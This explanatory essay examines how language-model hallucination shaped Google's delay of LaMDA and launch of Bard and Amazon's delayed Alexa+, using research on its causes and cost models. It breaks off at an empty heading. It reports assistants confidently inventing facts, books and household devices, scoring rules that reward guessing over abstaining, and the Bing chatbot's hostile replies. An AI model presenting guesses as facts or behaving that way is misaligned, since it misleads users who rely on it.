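# How hallucination affects large consumer technology firms' decisions to release AI assistants

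## Why assistants give confident wrong answers, and what a firm weighs before release

An AI assistant is a consumer product that answers questions or carries out requests using a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Examples include the newer versions of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, and the AI answers that Google shows with its search results. All of them sometimes present a false or unsupported statement as fact, an error that researchers call hallucination. Since 2020, Google, Amazon and Apple have considered this risk when deciding to delay, limit or withdraw features meant for hundreds of millions of people, though its importance relative to other reasons varies from case to case.

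### Contradicting a text and inventing a fact

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, distinguishes two forms of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text the model was given. A summary that turns a delayed flight into a cancelled one would be an example. An answer is an extrinsic hallucination when the supplied text neither supports nor refutes it and the training data does not support it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels.

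Neither form is quite the same as falsehood. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out that if a supplied document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but still an intrinsic hallucination. An answer can also be false without counting as a hallucination. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That became false in 2024, but Bang and colleagues would not count it because it agrees with the training data. A customer who relies on the answer is still misled. The broader sense of hallucination, which covers any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, is therefore the useful one for product decisions.

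A product's design affects which form of hallucination is more likely. An assistant that answers from its training mostly risks inventing facts. One that summarises messages or uses retrieval (fetching documents, often by web search, to use in the answer) also risks misreporting its source. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in grid worlds, chess games and computer terminals, and found that the best now make almost no mistakes about facts directly in view, but still make mistakes about things they observed earlier.

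### How training produces false answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The text has no labels marking sentences as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI blog post, explains why some errors disappear at this stage and others remain. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so larger models stop getting them wrong, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern. The model learns that a date follows "was born on". If the training text never gave that person's birthday, the probability is spread over many dates. The program picks one of them, and the sentence reads as fluently as a true one.

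In the paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Its three answers were "03-07" (either 3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

A model's expected rate of confident wrong answers depends on how many facts are rare in its training text. The paper uses a method from Alan Turing, which takes the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample as an estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear thousands of times. A typical hard case is a date that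 appears in only one obituary.

Developers then train the model further, partly on human judgements of its answers. This second stage, called post-training, removes many errors, including common misconceptions, but it can also make the remaining errors sound more confident. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and training on their ratings teaches the model to answer in the style they prefer.

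The tests developers use to compare models also encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so abstaining (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know") scores the same as a mistake. Guessing a birthday at random therefore scores better on average than abstaining, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

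Rare facts and test scores are a better explanation for invented answers than for misread text. Models misread text partly because they process it in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

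Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to another cause: a common association can outweigh the words of the prompt. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions like this, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Google's Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions to mislead models, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. A second test gives better evidence about causes. Models had to pick which of two similar scientists matched a description. They often picked the wrong one even though they gave the deciding fact correctly when asked for it alone, so missing knowledge cannot explain those errors.

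### The bound of Kalai and colleagues

The central result of the 2025 paper links generating statements to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a sorting test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above a threshold, 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and it rejects the rest. For a model after pretraining, on training text free of errors, the theorem states:

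generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, where calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. To find δ, one compares the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities.

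The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the sorting test, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|) there. A wrong statement that passes the threshold has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output, which is at least twice that weight. True statements that fall below the threshold also count, because when a calibrated model assigns them too little probability, the missing probability goes largely to false statements.

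Birthdays illustrate the bound. For each person, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, the bound is 20% minus about 0.5% minus 1%. At least about 18.5% of the birthday statements it generates must then be errors, even if every date in its training text was correct.

The theorem concerns models straight from pretraining, which consumers do not use. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it responded "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim, proved by other researchers, that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. Responding "I don't know" would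 seem to count as a mismatch under that definition too, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

The bound is also only a minimum, so a low bound does not guarantee a low error rate. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, so models should rarely get references to them wrong, yet invented references have been a notorious fault. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the work, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

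The argument about tests proves that answering always beats abstaining when tests mark answers only as right or wrong, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in current products comes from developers pursuing high scores on such tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly objects that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment.

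In a suggestive result from the *Nature* paper, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions stated that only correct answers would earn credit, abstentions fell to 1.5% and wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The instructions did not change the model's knowledge, only how readily it answered, which a developer can set.

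### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero only when

p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, an answer is worth giving when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 9, the threshold is 90%. Ordinary tests set c at 0, so any guess is worth making.

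The choice of c changes how real models rank. The first three rows below give the *Nature* paper's results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, under the usual instructions. The scores are calculated from those results.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong (wrong-answer share) | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Abstained | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score with c = 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
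| Score with c = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with c = 9 | −171.2 | −670.6 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone. If wrong answers carry more than a small penalty, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, but a program that abstained on every question would have outscored both.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from a company that compares AI models, uses c = 1 for its main score. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly. By that formula, o4-mini's figure in the table would be 97% and GPT-5-mini's 25%, higher than their wrong-answer shares of 77% and 21%. Percentages from different tests are comparable only if the tests define them the same way.

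The same rule, applied loosely, explains why two firms can both judge a model correctly and still disagree about releasing it. Take an assistant that is right 85% of the time. For a start-up with few users and little reputation to lose, c might be 1, so each answer brings an average gain of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. An established firm might set c at 9, because a wrong answer also damages trust in its other products. Its average result is 0.85 − (9 × 0.15) = −0.50, so it holds the assistant back while the start-up releases it.

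No firm publishes its c, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, has described what goes into it. Its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 warns investors that new products, including those that use AI, could harm its brands, and that users "may lose confidence" if it handles misinformation badly. Advertising, which depends on those users, brought in more than 70% of Alphabet's revenue. The filing adds that lesser-known competitors can interpret laws aggressively without comparable scrutiny, though this remark is about law enforcement in general, not false answers. Such lists of risks are also partly legal routine. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on corporate conduct, describes the danger to Alphabet from AI misinformation more strongly and cites lawsuits already under way, though its letter is advocacy. The Decoder's news analysis, *Apple's Siri delays reveal broader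 challenges of scaling generative AI*, draws a contrast with OpenAI, which can release an unfinished feature as a "research preview".

Holding back an assistant also harms the firm, but the simple rule counts that harm as zero. Alphabet also warns in its filing that new entrants may change how people look for information. If each unanswered question loses the firm users worth d, release is worthwhile when p exceeds (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 9, if a rival's launch raises d from 0 to 1, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%, and the established firm now releases the assistant it had been holding back, even though the model has not improved.

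### Rate, volume and severity

The number of wrong answers is the error rate multiplied by the number of answers. If an assistant has 100 million users who each ask two questions a day, and 1% of the answers are wrong, it gives 2 million wrong answers a day. A start-up with the same model and 100,000 users who ask as often would give 2,000. If the large firm halved its error rate while use doubled, its assistant would still give 2 million wrong answers a day.

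Volume multiplies right answers as well as wrong ones, so scale alone does not make a worthwhile product harmful, but it does make rare events routine. If one in every 10,000 wrong answers is dangerous, such as a wrong dose of a medicine, the large firm gives 200 dangerous answers a day and the start-up gives one every five days. Journalists and regulators are much more likely to find the large firm's, and a single widely shared example can harm the firm more than thousands of errors that nobody noticed.

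A few severe errors can do more harm than many minor ones. If an ordinary error in this example does one cent of harm, 2 million of them cost $20,000 a day. If a dangerous error does $10,000 of harm, 200 of them cost $2 million a day. About one in 10,000 errors then causes almost all of the damage, and a firm could halve its overall error rate without preventing any of the dangerous ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry, which can do a great deal.

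### The choices before and after release

A firm that doubts its assistant has more options than yes or no.

| Choice | Effect on errors | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | No customer sees one | Rivals gain users, and the firm learns little about real use |
| Test with a few users | Few errors, mostly before people who expect them | Rare errors may not show up |
| Ship as an optional beta | Only people who opt in meet them, with a warning | The firm's name is still on the product |
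| Restrict the topics | Fewer errors where they would do most harm | The assistant is less useful, and some questions slip past the filter |
| Release fully | Errors grow with use | The firm bears the whole volume |
| Withdraw | No new errors | The firm concedes a fault in public, and old errors stay in circulation |

Firms often combine staged release with limits on topics. They open a feature to growing groups of users, run checks between stages, and may keep some topics closed throughout. Firms can also address confident wrong answers by training the model itself to abstain more often.

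Small trials can miss rare but dangerous answers. At the rates above, a month's trial with 1,000 users asking two questions a day would yield 60,000 answers, about 600 of them wrong. That is enough to estimate the ordinary error rate, but if one answer in a million is dangerous, there is about a 94% chance that the trial would produce none. On the first day of full release, the firm should expect 200. To find dangerous answers before then, testers have to deliberately ask the questions likely to produce them.

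## Google's delay of LaMDA and launch of Bard, 2020 to 2023

Google had a working chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but hardly anyone outside the company could use it. Managers turned down repeated requests to release it, then announced a public chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It is unclear how much false answers explain the delay, because people at Google have given different reasons at different times.

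### Meena and the first refusals

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started a chatbot named Meena as a side project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes the result, a language model trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Paid online workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two criteria, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot.

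This score gave little information about hallucination. It counted factually wrong replies as not making sense, along with confusing or illogical ones, and the researchers gave no separate figure for factual errors. Their fixed set of test conversations was mostly small talk, with no questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. The score also penalised abstention. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it averaged 35%. In one sample conversation, Meena told a joke and, when asked where it came from, claimed to have heard it in the food court at a mall. Such an invention is harmless in banter, but a search company has to worry about similar inventions in answers to factual questions.

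The team wanted to release Meena, even in a limited form. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, which relies heavily on unnamed people familiar with the work, reports that Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said the reason given was that the chatbot did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. Some employees were also thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. Both concerns were mainly about offensive or biased output. The Meena paper fits this account, since it describes a filter for sensitive and toxic replies but no check on facts.

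### How Google measured LaMDA's unsupported claims

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, treated unsupported statements as a separate problem with its own measure, groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the share whose claims an authoritative source can support.

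To measure groundedness, the researchers gave the model 784 turns of conversation on various topics and collected its next replies. Three crowd workers read each reply, noted whether it made a factual claim and judged whether a known source confirmed the claim. The researchers used the majority's answer. Groundedness is close to the opposite of hallucination, though a source can be wrong and a claim without a source can be true.

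Making the model larger raised groundedness after pretraining somewhat, from 45% for a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 57.9% for one with 137 billion. The team then trained the model further on crowd workers' ratings of quality and safety, and finally taught it to look things up.

LaMDA first drafted a reply, then sent a query to tools that included a search system, a calculator and a translator. After reading the result, it either wrote another query or gave the user a revised reply. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's draft named her as an influence on the painter Joan Miró. This is implausible because she held no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, when most of Miró's career was over. The search results contained nothing to support the claim, and LaMDA replaced it with the fact that she had practised Japanese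 flower arrangement, adding a link.

The table gives results for the largest model. The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The paper's second measure, informativeness, is the share of all replies that make a supported claim. The last two columns come from dividing one measure by the other.

| Version of the 137-billion-parameter model | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies that make a factual claim | Replies with an unsupported claim |
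|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| After quality and safety training | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| LaMDA, with lookup | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

Letting the model look up information raised its groundedness by about five percentage points. It also led the model to make factual claims more often, so the share of all replies with an unsupported claim hardly changed, remaining at nearly one in four. These figures describe a model from early 2022 and are not comparable with hallucination rates from other tests.

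LaMDA could also give wrong or nonsensical answers even when it could look things up. When a user asked how many apples remain after giving away 18,371 of 184,624, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253. The user rephrased the question, and LaMDA answered 6, with a link to a homework site. In another conversation, it correctly said that Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the moon, then said he had brought back moon rocks. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that crowd workers with access to search scored far higher than LaMDA on groundedness, and they described LaMDA as a recipe for production-ready versions rather than a finished product. Google had therefore documented LaMDA's accuracy problems ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

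### Limited demonstrations and two departures

The public first heard of LaMDA in May 2021, when Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, presented two prerecorded conversations at the company's annual conference. The chatbot played Pluto in one and a paper aeroplane in the other. A chatbot playing a role can still make factual errors, although its inventions look like part of the performance. When Thoppilan and colleagues had LaMDA play Mount Everest, crowd workers could not trace the facts in about 30% of its replies to a known source.

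Fox Business reports that De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, offer a public demo and put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve a public demo, and in at least one instance they again cited safety and fairness standards. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play well-known figures such as Socrates. In an interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said, "we decided we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

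Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but dropped the plan after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside Google. He has a personal stake in this account, since Google fired him that year and has said his concerns lacked merit.

At that conference, Google did present AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that users got access in August, but only through structured scenarios instead of open conversation. Google also let some writers try its model. According to Fortune (2023), one of them, Robin Sloan, found Google's caution sincere, though the model's prose was dull, full of clichés and at times biased about gender. These trials limited the harm from errors, but they also gave Google little chance to learn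 how many people would want an open-ended chatbot despite its mistakes.

### Galactica, ChatGPT and the December 2022 meeting

In mid-November 2022, Meta's experience seemed to justify Google's delay. Meta had trained Galactica, its language model for science, on a curated collection of scientific knowledge instead of unfiltered web text. *Galactica* (2022) reported that the model correctly answered 20.4% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM, and scored 68.2% on a test of scientific equations, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta put a demo online but withdrew it within days, after scientists showed that it wrote false text in the style of real research. Curating the training text had raised the model's scores but had not stopped it from inventing things. Meta had also presented Galactica as a tool for organising scientific knowledge,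 where invented facts are especially damaging.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later as a research preview, a label that prepared users for faults. People close to the industry did not expect much of it. The investor Elad Gil, who has spoken to some of the people who worked on ChatGPT, recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint that it was "a little bit of a buried launch." People flocked to ChatGPT even though it often gave wrong answers with confidence.

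ChatGPT's release made it riskier for Google to keep waiting. In December 2022, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* argued that a long delay could now lose Google the market. It added that ChatGPT would draw criticism that might otherwise have fallen on Google, and that ChatGPT's mistakes would make users sceptical of chatbots. Wrong answers from Google's own chatbot may therefore have become less damaging, although users might still have held Google to a higher standard. Fortune (2022) noted that Alphabet, already well known, gained less from publicity than OpenAI did and had to preserve consumers' trust while adding AI to existing products.

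At a staff meeting in mid-December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, having had LaMDA "for a while". CNBC reported the answers, and other outlets relayed them. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. Gizmodo reports that he also mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, and said that some publicly available models "make stuff up" when unsure. Pichai and Dean were concerned that a chatbot's errors would damage confidence in Google's more trusted products. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of ‘risk’* describes the main fear as answers that sound right but are badly wrong.

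These accounts all rest on CNBC's report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The remarks are still the best evidence from the time that hallucination affected the decision, because Pichai and Dean were both senior and were answering a direct question about it. But they were speaking to employees who feared that Google had fallen behind, so they had a reason to make the delay sound deliberate.

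Dean told the same meeting that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Google soon declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and Pichai told several groups to concentrate on AI prototypes and products, according to a *New York Times* report recounted in Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?*

### Bard's launch

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard drew on information from the web and was based partly on work by De Freitas and Shazeer. Google said it had improved LaMDA's accuracy and safety over the years, but it did not claim to have solved the problem. It told Fox Business that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because of the current excitement it wanted testers to have Bard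 even if it wasn't perfect.

In its first demonstration, Bard falsely credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004, long before the Webb telescope was launched. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet's shares fell sharply and that an employee at a later staff meeting called the demonstration "demoralizing" and asked what had really happened. The drop in share price shows how much a single error could matter to Google, but the error may not have caused all of it. Investors were also reacting to Microsoft's challenge to Google in search, and a poor demonstration that week suggested that Google might not be ready to respond.

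That month, users also reported inaccurate answers from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and disturbing or hostile replies when they pushed it. Microsoft described the product as a work in progress and kept it open to a limited group of users, but capped the length of conversations to reduce aggressive and creepy replies. The cap could do little about a false answer to a user's first question. Microsoft's preview had included factual errors, as Google's had, but Microsoft changed the product within weeks because of the strange conversations.

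Google tried to lower expectations by presenting Bard as a companion for creative work rather than as search. According to Fortune, a speaker at the staff meeting acknowledged the difficulty with that plan, saying, "We can't stop users from trying to use it like search." Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared language models to a child who makes up a plausible answer because they think they have to give one. She said Google was training its models to recognise when to admit ignorance. People who had used tools built on LaMDA's technology told Fox Business that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

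Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. The following month, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested it before release had warned that it gave false and even dangerous advice. According to Fortune (2023), Bard answered a user's question about inflation by inventing the titles of several economics books and summarising them, and Pichai acknowledged on the television programme *60 Minutes* that such hallucinations were still common. In November 2025, Tubefilter (2025) quoted him as saying that people should "not blindly trust everything" AI tools say. The risk of false answers had been an argument for keeping the chatbot inside Google in December 2022, but after the launch users became partly responsible for catching them.

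### Advertising, offensive output and doubts about demand

Google had a financial reason to keep people using ordinary search. Search advertising supplied most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and current and former employees told Fox Business that executives worried about risks to that business and to the company's reputation. TheWrap explained that Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation. Even a perfectly accurate chatbot would have had this problem. Google also worried about angering publishers, who would lose visitors if a chatbot summarised their pages.

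Protecting advertising revenue explains Google's decision to keep LaMDA out of search better than it explains the earlier refusals. Google also refused to give a few outside researchers access, which would have barely reduced search revenue. The launch of Bard does not show whether Google had been protecting its advertising or worrying about false answers. With either motive, a firm might hold a chatbot back while it had no serious rival, then release one quickly when users threatened to leave.

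There is more direct evidence for fear of offensive output in the early years. It fits the reason given for refusing to release Meena, and Pichai raised it again on Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He said that the version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He said Google did not yet have a full version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings. He gave this as the reason AI Test Kitchen was so restricted. He also said that years of measuring search quality had given the company a higher bar for releasing products.

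The LaMDA paper offers a rough check on the claim about toxicity. On a test built from deliberate attempts to provoke the model, 95.2% of its replies met the safety objectives, up from 88% before the additional training. Unsupported claims were more common than unsafe replies, but they were measured in a separate test whose conversations were too different for the rates to be compared directly. Offensive replies could still have worried managers more, even at a lower rate, if each one did more damage. The paper does not show whether Pichai saw this version or an earlier one.

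Some at Google also underestimated how much people would want a chatbot. In a December 2025 talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google "messed up" by investing too little after its researchers published the transformer design in 2017. He also said "we were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", which could refer to false answers, offensive ones or both. Pichai, too, said on the podcast that the opportunity had not been entirely obvious, and suggested that OpenAI may have seen progress sooner because it was more noticeable in computer programming. But De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues years earlier that chatbots would transform search. Doubt about demand helps explain why Google did not hurry, but not why executives turned down the small trials that the chatbot's developers were asking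 for.

The later accounts need some caution because the people giving them have reputations to protect. NDTV reports that in October 2025 Pichai said Google's chatbot had still had many issues and had not reached a level at which "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He thus presents the delay as prudent. Brin presents it partly as a mistake, so his account is harder to dismiss as self-defence, and he still mentions fear of what chatbots might say.

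Hallucination was probably one of several reasons Google delayed releasing LaMDA, and it mattered more in late 2022 than in 2020. While LaMDA was an experiment in conversation, the recorded objections mostly concerned safety and fairness. After ChatGPT showed that people would ask a chatbot ordinary search questions, wrong answers directly threatened what Google was known for. Google still released Bard while its chief executive considered hallucinations common, because ChatGPT had made waiting riskier.

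## Amazon's delayed release of a generative Alexa

Amazon demonstrated a generative version of its voice assistant, Alexa, in September 2023, six months after Google opened Bard to the public, but customers waited another year and a half for it. Google had launched Bard as a separate product. Amazon was rebuilding an assistant that people already used for music, lights and timers on about 500 million devices, so a bad release could spoil a product that worked.

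### From demonstration to launch

At the demonstration, David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, said "Alexa, let's chat" and asked about his favourite football team. Amazon promised a free preview in the United States soon. Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on large AI models, told VentureBeat that Alexa was "grounded" in real-time knowledge because it was linked to thousands of devices and services.

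The preview did not reach the general public. Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees for *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI*. One said the model "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria" for release. Hallucinations and occasional toxic output made a wide release risky, and a former manager said it was very hard to test every aspect of such a system. Amazon replied that the former employees' information was dated and that it was still testing the feature on small groups of customers.

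Amazon then repeatedly missed its target dates. Engadget's *Amazon's AI lead says technical issues are holding back Alexa AI* reports that the company had planned to release the new Alexa in October 2024. Del Rey (2024), in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, found at least three target dates that year for a public announcement, the last of them 14 November. Amazon unveiled the product, now called Alexa+, on 26 February 2025. The Washington Post had reported on 14 February that customers would not get it until 31 March or later. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*, which summarises that report, one reason was that the assistant had answered test questions incorrectly.

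### What "close to zero" could mean

In January 2025 Prasad told the Financial Times that "hallucinations have to be close to zero" and called them an open problem in the industry. He also named response speed and reliability as hurdles, but gave no number for any of them. The interview also appeared in The Irish Times as *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025).

The missing number matters because of Alexa's scale. Amazon told Goldman that customers interact with Alexa tens of millions of times an hour. At a low estimate of 20 million an hour, that is 480 million interactions a day. Alexa would produce 4.8 million hallucinations a day if 1% of interactions contained one, 48,000 at a rate of one in 10,000, and 480 at one in a million. These figures are too high in one respect, because a command such as "stop" gives the model little to invent. But even if only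 a tenth of interactions carried any risk, a hallucination in one in 10,000 of those would mean 4,800 a day. A former senior member of the Alexa team told the Financial Times that, at Amazon's scale, invented answers could occur many times a day and damage its brand.

The older Alexa had also given false answers. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes cases of it repeating false claims and crediting them to the organisations that had debunked them. Amazon said its software had taken the claims out of context. The older Alexa only looked up text that somebody had written, so Amazon could trace its errors and fix them one at a time, whereas a language model can produce a new error for any question.

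### Errors in speech and in action

A speaker without a screen gives one answer, usually with no source, and leaves the listener nothing to look at afterwards, whereas a search page shows several results with links. When a tester for Notebookcheck asked about Lake Neufeld in Austria, Alexa+ replied that it was only a few metres deep, probably confusing it with Lake Neusiedl. The tester noticed the error only because they knew that divers visit the lake. The chat function in the Alexa app answered the same question correctly every time, so the error would have been hard to report or reproduce.

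Some listeners cannot check whether an answer is correct. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) praised the long, detailed answers that Alexa+ gave the reviewer's five-year-old son. One explained how aeroplanes are made, which the reviewer admitted knowing nothing about.

Alexa also acts on what the model produces. PYMNTS's *Amazon Hits Snags in Revamping Alexa Into Agentic AI* gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that orders the wrong product or invents the quantity. Consumer Reports describes a real case in which Alexa+, asked to book an Uber, got both the home address and the destination wrong, although it stated the home address correctly when asked separately. A timer set for the wrong length can ruin a meal, and a false report that the front door is locked can leave a house unlocked all night.

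The rule that an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c) also applies to actions. If playing the wrong song does as much harm as playing the right one does good, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If unlocking a door by mistake does 999 times as much harm as unlocking it correctly does good, c is 999 and the threshold is 99.9%. Asking for confirmation reduces the harm from mistakes, but it takes time, and many people use a voice assistant because it is quicker than a phone.

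### How Alexa+ divides the work

The original Alexa combined small machine-learning models with thousands of hand-written rules, and it answered factual questions by searching a defined set of facts. In Alexa+, language models interpret the request and select an action, which conventional software carries out. Units that Amazon (2025) calls "experts" connect the models to the software. Each expert is a group of systems, instructions and APIs (sets of commands that let one program operate another) for one kind of task.

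Luu Tran, an engineer on the project, explained the sequence in a December 2025 talk, of which Kazuya, in *Building and managing conversational AI at scale*, published an automatically generated transcript. A colleague of Tran's asks Alexa+ for an alert if a dog named Daisy has not been fed by noon. The request then passes through these steps:

1. The model chooses an expert, which could be the one for reminders, notifications or calendars.
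2. It chooses one of that expert's APIs, such as the command that creates a reminder.
3. It works out which details the command needs, such as a time, a condition and a message.
4. It fills in each detail, using what Alexa knows about the household.
5. Conventional software runs the command.

The model makes a choice in each of the first four steps, and errors accumulate. If each choice is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 96% of the time. To get 99.9% of requests right, each choice would have to be right about 99.975% of the time. Tran said that choosing the wrong expert is especially hard to recover from.

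Models also hallucinated devices. They sent commands to lights that did not exist, or treated a home with 5 speakers as having 67 and sent music to one that wasn't there. Supplying a list of the household's devices helps, but a list of lights makes the model worse at handling a request for music. Tran's team had the same problem with worked examples. Adding one for each bug improved results at first but then reduced accuracy, because the instructions became too long and sometimes contradictory, and the engineers had to remove many of the examples.

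For factual questions, Alexa+ relies on grounding, which ties each answer to a supporting source. Amazon described this in a technical post on launch day and listed the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets as news sources. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, said that "information experts" gather relevant facts for the models. Other software checks the models' inputs and outputs. Amazon also uses simpler machine-learning models where a language model would be excessive, for example to answer questions about a school timetable a parent has uploaded.

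Some of these safeguards slow the assistant down. A model is sometimes more accurate when it writes out its reasoning first, but Tran said that generating text takes far longer than reading it, so the team turned off written reasoning in the released product. To save time, a small, fast model can guess the right expert while a larger model works on the same request. If they disagree, the system discards the guess. Acting on the guess early is safe only for steps that do no harm or can be undone, which excludes placing an order or unlocking a door.

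### Response time, lost functions and organisation

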